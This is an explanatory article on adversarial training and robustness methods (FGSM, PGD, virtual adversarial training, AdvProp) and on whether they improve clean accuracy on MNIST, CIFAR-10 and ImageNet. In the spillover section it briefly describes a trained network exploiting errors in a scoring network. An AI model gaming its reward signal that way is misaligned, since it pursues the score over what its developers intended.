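# Robustness techniques that improve standard machine learning performance

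## Robustness, accuracy and the question of spillover

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when someone tampers with its inputs, when noise or bad weather degrades them, or when they differ from its training data. A model can score very well on a standard test and still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the test, and such failures are dangerous in a car or a hospital. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists robustness as one of four open problems in machine learning safety, along with monitoring (noticing hazards), alignment (giving models objectives that match human values) and external safety (protecting the setting in which a model runs).

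Networks trained with some robustness techniques have also done better on ordinary data, made better starting points for new tasks, or scored higher on tests of language understanding. Safety researchers disagree about whether this side effect is desirable.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, a photograph of a panda, then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists. The two pictures look the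 same to a human. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the change is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because each letter either changes or stays the same. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) attacked a network that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. One item described the optimistic "mood" in the township of Soweto on its hundredth birthday. The network classified it as world news with 57% confidence, but when "mood" was misspelled as "mooP", it chose science and technology with 95% confidence. Such edits barely affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy on the same task fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

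Both attacks work under a perturbation budget, written epsilon ($\varepsilon$), which is the largest change the adversary may make. The budget has to be defined in terms of a particular measure of change. For images the usual measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 units. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so it allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. For text, Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attack alter at most 10% of a document's characters, and it needed 4.18% on average. A budget can also be too large for a useful test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the adversary may move each by more than 0.5, it can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

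Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test data. It is the number that most people mean when they call a model accurate.

Corruption robustness is accuracy under damage that nobody designed, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. In image recognition, it is usually measured on ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the test images from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-C as applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each, which makes 75 tests. The corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, whereas an adversary computes a new change for each network and image.

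### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the network that does best on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs are drawn from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it (in practice, over the training set). $\theta$ is the network's parameters, all the numbers that training can adjust. $L$ is the loss, which increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The whole expression means choosing the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible.

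Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples generated against the current model, alone or mixed with ordinary data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the pure version its standard form by adding one operation inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

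Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget permits. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the defence, which adjusts the parameters to keep that worst-case loss small. A network that brought the whole objective close to zero would resist every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

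No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between attacks and updates. An attack program finds a $\delta$ that gives a high loss for each picture in a batch. Training then updates the parameters once to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and the attack starts again against the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that such an update lowers the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

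### The two standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues supplied the simpler way of finding a bad $\delta$, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel's value increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Each pixel then changes by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step.

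One explanation for why such a crude step works is that many small changes to the input add up. Suppose a single unit of a network multiplies $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$, and each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 100,000 inputs, the shift is 7, though no single input has changed perceptibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel out on average. This is one reason why adversarial robustness and corruption robustness can differ.

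The single step is quick, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for speed and not to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

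The superscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves it back to the nearest permitted picture, which under the $\ell_\infty$ norm means clipping each pixel. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units from where it began, so without the projection it could exceed the budget.

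They had two reasons to trust PGD. First, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, it ended in many different places, but the loss at those places was nearly the same. This suggests that gradient-based methods could not easily find a much worse change. Second, training against the single-step attack, which takes less computation, failed when the perturbation budget was large. The networks adapted to the narrow family of examples that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

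Seven attack steps need seven gradient computations before the one that updates the parameters, so each batch takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. This matters for every claim that adversarial training makes a network better at something, because an ordinary network might also improve with eight times the computation. A compute-matched comparison, in which the baseline gets the same total computation as the method under test, removes that doubt, but many papers in this field do not include one.

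### The usual price

Pure adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cited drops of about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure refers to experiments by Mądry and colleagues, whose paper reports 95.2% accuracy for a wide network after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a gap nearer 8 points. Adversarial training enabled the network to classify 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks fared worse, and some of those trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training on the same architecture produced an accurate classifier.

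The price also depends on the budget and the network. When Xie and colleagues ran their own check on ImageNet, with a budget of 4 and a mid-sized network called EfficientNet-B3, clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. (They then described a way of mixing clean and adversarial pictures, AdvProp, under which accuracy rose instead.)

These networks are all old now, but the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy remains. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, treat it as an open problem that limits the use of adversarial training in practice. With a small network on CIFAR-10, their rerun of PGD training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. Their own method reached 83.69% and 47.94%. Both gains are modest, and some of the improvement may come from added computation, because the method attacks two altered copies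 of each picture. Their main comparisons include only adversarially trained networks, so they do not show how much clean accuracy the new method still loses relative to ordinary training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, also start from the observation that adversarial training often harms performance on clean data.

One early exception to the rule was a news-classification experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error rate on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. The comparison was not compute-matched, because adversarial training needed extra gradient computations and the researchers had tuned the share of characters to alter. As a control, they also trained on examples from a weaker attack, which tried random character changes without access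 to gradients. This raised the clean error to 8.60%, so extra misspelled text alone did not explain the gain. The experiment used a type of recurrent network that transformers have since displaced.

### Capabilities spillover and four kinds of gain

When work done for robustness or safety also improves general performance, the gain is called capabilities spillover, or a capabilities externality. It is unclear whether robustness work that produces such a gain should count as safety research, capabilities research or both.

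Robustness matters for safety beyond image classification. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers may train one network to score outcomes and a second to earn high scores from the first. Training then pushes the second network to exploit errors in the first, much as an attack program searches for adversarial examples, and a scoring network that lacks robustness will reward the wrong behaviour. They define safety research by its aim of making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, so a technique can count as safety research even if it also raises accuracy. But this definition leaves open what effects the research has, and those effects will matter to someone who worries about the pace of AI progress.

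The effects of robustness techniques on standard performance are hard to measure, partly because greater capability can also make a model more robust. Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging a network, with ordinary training and no defence, made it both more accurate and more resistant to single-step attacks. A model that is robust and capable may therefore owe both qualities to its size. "Gain" can also mean four different things, some of which are better evidence of general capability than others.

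Clean accuracy is the most direct measure of spillover. If a network makes fewer mistakes on ordinary data, and the improvement holds on large datasets against a compute-matched baseline, the gain in capability is hard to dispute. An improvement of two thirds of a percentage point in classifying news items, without such a baseline, is rather weak evidence.

Transfer learning means reusing a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans might start with a network already trained to recognize everyday objects. Better transfer is arguably closer to general capability than clean accuracy is, since the features have to be useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. In principle, a network could lose accuracy on its original test and still be a better starting point for other tasks.

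The benefit of making a network more robust to shifted data depends on the kind of shift. Xie and colleagues report that ResNet-50, for years a standard image network, classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but only 3.1% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because they are hard. It classified 8.0% correctly on Stylized-ImageNet, which keeps the shapes of objects but changes their textures. Closing these gaps would make a network both safer and more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which may be tilted or half hidden, and which a driver should sometimes ignore, as when a traffic officer holds one upside down. A driving system that handles these cases drives better, and there is little point in asking whether the improvement counts as safety or capability. Learning to handle only one kind of artificial blur improves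 a network far less.

The last kind consists of properties that accuracy does not measure. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. People who must decide when to overrule a model need calibration, but it implies little about skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but shows no ability to tell a rainy day from a dry one. Perceptually aligned features, which are internal features whose gradients or visualizations show patterns that people recognize, also help people inspect a model whether or not it is more accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that adversarial training had made the weights of their network for handwritten digits more localized and easier to interpret.

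## Adversarial training as a regularizer on small image datasets

The first reports that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy came from small image datasets, where the main obstacle is overfitting. A network with many parameters and few training images can fit those images almost perfectly and still do much worse on new ones. A regularizer is anything added to training that narrows this gap between training and test performance. For instance, weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off random units at each training step so the network cannot depend on any one of them.

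In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried adversarial examples as a regularizer on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network that also used weight decay, and its test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout. They saw this gain only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers.

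Szegedy and colleagues' attack was too slow for wide use because it had to solve a separate optimization problem for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was part of the reason nobody had yet shown that adversarial training could improve results beyond dropout on a leading benchmark. Their fast gradient sign method was quick enough to make large experiments practical.

### The penalty in logistic regression

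Goodfellow and colleagues explained the regularizing effect with logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this family. It has one weight per input and separates two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, by the sign of the score $w\cdot x+b$. Ordinary training minimizes the average of

$$\zeta\big(-y(w\cdot x+b)\big),\qquad \zeta(z)=\log(1+e^{z})$$

The softplus function $\zeta$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with the classifier's confidence.

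The worst attack works as it did on the single unit described earlier: every input moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$, here in the direction that lowers the margin. Together the inputs lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training on the worst case therefore means minimizing the average of

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

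In a linear model with 100 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and a budget of 0.1 per input, the absolute weights add up to 50, so the adversary can lower the margin by 5. Noise that moves each input by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the margin by only about 0.5 ($0.1\times0.5\times\sqrt{100}$). An example with a margin of 4 has an ordinary logistic loss of 0.018. The adversary can lower that margin to −1, which raises the loss to 1.31. Noise that lowers the margin by 0.5 raises the loss only to 0.030.

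The new term resembles $L^1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. In adversarial training, however, the sum is inside the softplus function, so its effect on the loss can become very small when the margin is large. If the same weights gave an example a margin of 12, the adversary would reduce it to 7, the loss would be 0.0009, and shrinking the weights would barely lower it. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 5 to the loss at any margin.

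Scaling up the weights does not reduce the penalty. If $w$ and $b$ double in the first example, the margin rises to 8 but the adversary's shift rises to 10. The ordinary loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003, while the adversarial loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13. Only weights that put the example farther from the boundary, relative to the budget, will help. Sometimes no such weights exist, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training then worsens underfitting, the failure to fit even the training data. Their logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack.

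Weight decay overestimates the damage an adversary can do even more when a network has several outputs. It treats each output as though the adversary could attack it separately, when in fact a single change to the image has to work against all of them. In experiments on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with a perturbation budget of 0.25, but an $L^1$ coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not reduce test error.

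### Results on handwritten digits

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean picture and its adversarial version:

$$\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and this network already used dropout. Training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change that large. The improvement amounts to ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits, which could easily be chance.

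The network still made errors on adversarial versions of its training images, so the researchers enlarged it from 240 units per layer to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. Adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for methods that ignore which pixels are neighbours, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% achieved by a deep Boltzmann machine trained with dropout.

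A reduction of about 36 mistakes is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers also changed the rule for stopping training. Training usually stops when the error on held-out digits no longer falls. That error levelled off early, so they tracked the error on adversarial versions of the held-out digits instead, which gave a clearer signal. They also did not include a baseline trained with the same amount of compute. Adversarial training probably helped, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

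The effect on robustness was much larger. Error on single-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Control maxout networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the noise. The researchers also reported that neither noise nor weight decay reproduced the regularizing effect on clean digits. Later experiments on the same dataset cast some doubt on the claim about noise.

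### Noise and gradient penalties as precursors

Training on slightly altered inputs was not a new idea in 2013. Christopher Bishop had shown in 1995 that adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty that favours smooth functions. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a similar equivalence for adversarial training. For a small change, the loss is approximately linear:

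$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_xL$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst $\delta$ again moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so

$$\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_1$$

Adversarial training with a small budget is therefore nearly the same as penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The form of the penalty depends on the norm used for the budget; an $\ell_2$ budget, for example, penalizes the gradient's Euclidean length. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalized this gradient in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, though Lyu and colleagues later believed that theirs was the first general method to do so in complex models.

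The equivalence holds only for small budgets. In the logistic regression example, with a margin of 4 and a budget of 0.1, the gradient penalty gives an adversarial loss of 0.108, while the true value is 1.31. With a budget of 0.001, the predicted increase is within 3% of the true one. The adversarial training of 2014 was therefore new because it took a step of realistic size against the current network and measured the resulting loss. It was still unclear how much of the gain in clean accuracy depended on choosing the worst direction and how much any perturbation would have provided.

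### Virtual adversarial training

The best evidence on this comes from virtual adversarial training, a method designed for another purpose. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label of each picture, because the adversary tries to raise the loss for that label. Labels are expensive in many applications, so semi-supervised learning tries to use many unlabelled pictures alongside a few labelled ones. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the need for labels by searching for the small change that most alters the network's current prediction, which serves as a "virtual" label whether or not it is right.

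They developed the method further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017). For each picture the penalty is

$$R(x,\theta)=D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\;p(y|x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\big],\qquad r_{\text{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\;p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big]$$

Here $p(y|x,\theta)$ is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and $\hat\theta$ is the current parameters, which the update treats as fixed. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus the average of $R$ over all images, labelled or not.

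A single gradient cannot find $r_{\text{vadv}}$. At $r=0$ the two predictions coincide, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero in every direction. Its curvature does depend on the direction. For small $r$,

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\top}Hr$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is the one in which $D$ curves upward most steeply, which is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

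Computing that eigenvector directly would take far too long for an image with thousands of inputs, so Miyato and colleagues approximated it by power iteration. They start from a random unit vector $d$, multiply it by $H$ and rescale the result to length one. The multiplication scales the component of $d$ along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. If $d$ starts with equal components along two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the ratio of those components is 10 to 1 after one round and 100 to 1 after two. They can find $Hd$ without computing $H$ itself, because $Hd$ is approximately the gradient of $D$ a tiny distance $\xi$ along $d$, divided by $\xi$. One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, the error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

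Miyato and colleagues showed how unlabelled data can help in a toy experiment, training a small network on eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in a plane. Early in training, the network's decision boundary cut through clusters of points. The penalty was high near the boundary because a small step there changes the prediction. Reducing the penalty moved the boundary out of the clusters, so the network gave every point in a cluster the same label as its few labelled members.

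On real images, the benefit was greatest where labels were scarcest. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the 2015 version of virtual adversarial training cut test error from 21.98% to 2.33%. With 1,000 labels, error fell from 7.25% to 1.36%, and with 3,000 it fell from 4.32% to 1.25%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, error with 1,000 labels fell from 43.21% to 24.63%. These comparisons overstate the method's benefit because the baseline network learned only from the labelled images, while virtual adversarial training also used tens of thousands of unlabelled ones.

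The 2017 experiments included a fairer control, random perturbation training, which applies the same penalty to the same unlabelled pictures but skips the power iteration, so the perturbation's direction stays random. With 100 labelled digits, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training. The larger convolutional networks used in 2017 also led to much lower errors on SVHN. The results below are without image augmentation. The Π model is an earlier semi-supervised method that runs the same picture through the network twice with different random disturbances and penalizes differences between the outputs.

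| Method | Error on SVHN, 1,000 labels | Error on CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, smaller network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Virtual adversarial training, smaller network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Π model, larger network | 5.43% | 16.55% |
| Virtual adversarial training, larger network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| The same with an entropy penalty | 4.28% | 13.15% |

The entropy penalty in the last row pushes the network towards confident predictions and is unrelated to adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training needed the penalty to overtake the Π model on SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10. With shifted and flipped training images as well, the combination reached an error rate of 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10.

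Perturbing images in the worst direction mattered less when every label was available. On the full MNIST training set, Miyato and colleagues' plain network had an error rate of 1.11%. Random perturbations lowered it to 0.84%, which was most of the gain from adversarial training with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of Goodfellow and colleagues (0.79%). Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget reached 0.71%, and virtual adversarial training reached 0.64%. Unlike ordinary noise training, the random version penalizes changes in the prediction, which may explain why it did so much better than the noise that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried. Miyato and colleagues tuned each method on held-out digits, so unequal tuning probably does not explain the ranking.

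Extra computation does not explain the advantage of adversarial perturbations over random ones. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update. This takes more computation than one round of power iteration, but the random version still performed worse. They did not run a similar test for the plain network.

On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues reduced the error from 6.67% with dropout alone to 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial training. DenseNet, a much deeper network of the same period, reached 3.46% without either kind of perturbation, so a better architecture helped considerably more than the regularizer. Virtual adversarial training still improved accuracy by almost one point, whereas Mądry and colleagues saw a drop of about 8 points on the same dataset. Miyato and colleagues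 kept a separate loss term for clean images, used a much weaker attack and chose the perturbation size that gave the best accuracy on held-out clean data. Mądry and colleagues trained only on strong adversarial examples because they wanted security. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these choices mattered most.

From about 2019, methods that rely on strong image augmentation overtook virtual adversarial training in semi-supervised learning. FixMatch, which Google researchers published in 2020, takes the network's confident prediction on a lightly altered image and trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy. Like virtual adversarial training, it encourages consistent predictions on unlabelled images, but it uses distortions designed by people instead of a computed perturbation. Augmentation was already a close competitor in 2017, when a method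 using rotations, stretching and shearing reached an error rate of 11.29% on CIFAR-10, against 11.36% for virtual adversarial training without the entropy penalty. Today, people with few labels often start from a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset.

### Loss of accuracy on ImageNet

The gain in clean accuracy disappeared on a much larger dataset. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of the 32 pictures in each batch with single-step adversarial versions and gave these less weight in the loss function. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a somewhat deeper network. Adversarial training used more gradient computations for the same number of updates, so a lack of computation cannot explain the drops.

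Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the effect of adversarial training depended on the size of the dataset. Test error is the sum of training error and the gap between training and test error. A network that has memorized a few thousand digits has almost no training error, so nearly all its test error comes from the gap. A regularizer that narrows the gap by one point and adds a tenth of a point to the training error therefore lowers test error by 0.9 points. On ImageNet, even the best networks of 2016 still made many errors on their training images. Adversarial training made the task harder, which raised those errors further, and there was less overfitting to reduce. The same reasoning fits the MNIST results, where the larger, overfitted maxout network gained more from adversarial training than the smaller one, and where virtual adversarial training helped most with the fewest labels.

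Reduced overfitting on ImageNet may not fully explain why adversarial training lowered clean accuracy there, because other regularizers still helped. When Kurakin and colleagues turned off dropout or label smoothing (which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain), clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points. There was evidently still some overfitting for a regularizer to reduce, and adversarial examples may have hurt accuracy in some other way. AdvProp later turned the loss into a gain on ImageNet by changing how the network processes clean and adversarial images.

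The harm to clean accuracy also depended on how many of the 32 pictures in each batch were adversarial. With four, clean accuracy was 78.3%, against 78.2% for ordinary training, a difference well within chance variation. It was 78.1% with eight, 77.1% with 24 and 76.3% with all 32. Even four per batch raised accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 2 from 31.5% to 71.7%.

However, that robustness was narrow. Against a multi-step attack with a budget of 4, accuracy was 7.5% after the standard half-and-half training and 5.5% without adversarial training. Training on multi-step examples did not help either, and it significantly reduced clean accuracy.

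Kurakin and colleagues also found that single-step training can produce misleading results. When they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, the network classified up to 88.7% of adversarial pictures correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. The attack uses the true label to compute how to change each picture, and the change is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it, which they called label leaking. In the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits, too few to explain the classifier's improved resistance to the single-step attack. For ImageNet, they switched to an attack that doesn't need the true label because it pushes each picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

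## Adversarial examples as extra training data for ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues reported that adding adversarial examples to ImageNet training lowered accuracy. Xie and colleagues suspected that the harm came from mixing them with clean pictures, and that a network could still learn something useful from them. They first trained two EfficientNet image classifiers on adversarial examples alone for 175 epochs (passes through the training set), then finished on clean pictures. The large B7 model reached 84.8% accuracy, 0.3 points better than with clean pictures throughout, but the medium-sized B3 ended up 0.2 points worse. The clean phase may overwrite part of what a network learned in the adversarial phase, so they developed AdvProp, a method for training on both kinds of picture at once.

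### Batch normalization and mixed batches

AdvProp changes batch normalization, a type of layer in most image networks of that period. The layer standardizes each internal feature across the current batch of pictures and then rescales it:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value on one picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the batch. The scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned parameters. At test time the network may have to classify a single picture, so the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

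The method works best when the whole batch comes from one source. Suppose a feature has the values 0 and 2 on two clean pictures, and 6 and 8 on their adversarial versions. Each pair has a standard deviation of 1, so standardizing the pairs separately turns each into −1 and 1. All four values together have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so standardizing them together turns the clean values into −1.26 and −0.63. The difference between the clean values is then 0.63 instead of 2, and both are negative. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, which would make the two clean pictures indistinguishable on this feature.

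Xie and Yuille (2019) had observed in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that clean and adversarial images produce significantly different running averages in real networks, even though they pass through the same filters. Xie and colleagues proposed that this distribution mismatch was a key reason adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy.

### How AdvProp works

AdvProp gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalization layers with their own means, standard deviations, scales and offsets. Each training step then goes as follows:

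1. Take a batch of clean pictures and attack the network with PGD while the auxiliary layers are switched on. This produces one adversarial version of each picture.
2. Run the clean pictures through the network with the main normalization layers, and the adversarial pictures through it with the auxiliary ones. All other weights are the same for both.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

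The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to the parameters of B7 during training. They are removed afterward, so the finished network is exactly as large and as fast as an ordinary one. In their standard experiments, Xie and colleagues used mild attacks, with budgets from 1 to 4 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255 and at most five steps of size 1.

### Gains on ImageNet

The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet. In the third column, clean and adversarial pictures share one set of normalization layers.

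| Network | Clean pictures only | Both kinds, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 84.8% | – | 85.5% |

Xie and colleagues built a larger network, B8, to train with adversarial examples. It reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data, and beat a network that had over nine times as many parameters and was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

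The gains were much larger on unusual pictures. B7's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet. Even B3, which gained only 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet, improved by 5.1 points on ImageNet-C.

Larger networks did better with stronger attacks. B0 scored 77.6% with a budget of 1 and only 77.1% with a budget of 4, while B7 rose from 85.0% to 85.2% over the same range and reached 85.3% with a budget of 6. Xie and colleagues thought that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. For each network, they report the best result from four attack strengths, chosen on the same images used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates AdvProp's results. The choice of strength changes B7's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but it determines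 whether AdvProp improves B0 at all, since ordinary training already gave 77.3%.

All these EfficientNets were also trained with AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions such as rotation and shearing. With neither AutoAugment nor AdvProp, B7 scored 84.0%. AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points, AdvProp alone added 0.9 and the two together added 1.2, so their benefits overlap only slightly in a large network. In B0, adding AdvProp with a budget of 4 to AutoAugment lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

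### What the separate layers contribute

In the table, B7 already gained 0.6 points with shared normalization, and separate layers added only another 0.1, so the mismatch hypothesis can't explain most of the clean gain at that size.

Xie and colleagues pointed to two differences from earlier work. Their networks were stronger, and their attacks were weaker, with a budget of 4 instead of 16. A weaker attack changes pictures less, and a large network may find features that work for both clean and attacked pictures. In support of this, they classified clean test pictures with the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones, which lowered B0's accuracy by 3.4 points and B7's by only 1.9. But a large network and a weak attack cannot be enough, because ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points with shared normalization and a budget of 4. The architecture or the rest of the training recipe evidently matters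 too.

B7 improved more on unusual images with AdvProp's separate normalization layers than with shared ones. Shared layers achieved about half of AdvProp's reduction in ImageNet-C error, lowering it to 56.0, and raised ImageNet-A accuracy to 40.4%, compared with 44.7% for AdvProp.

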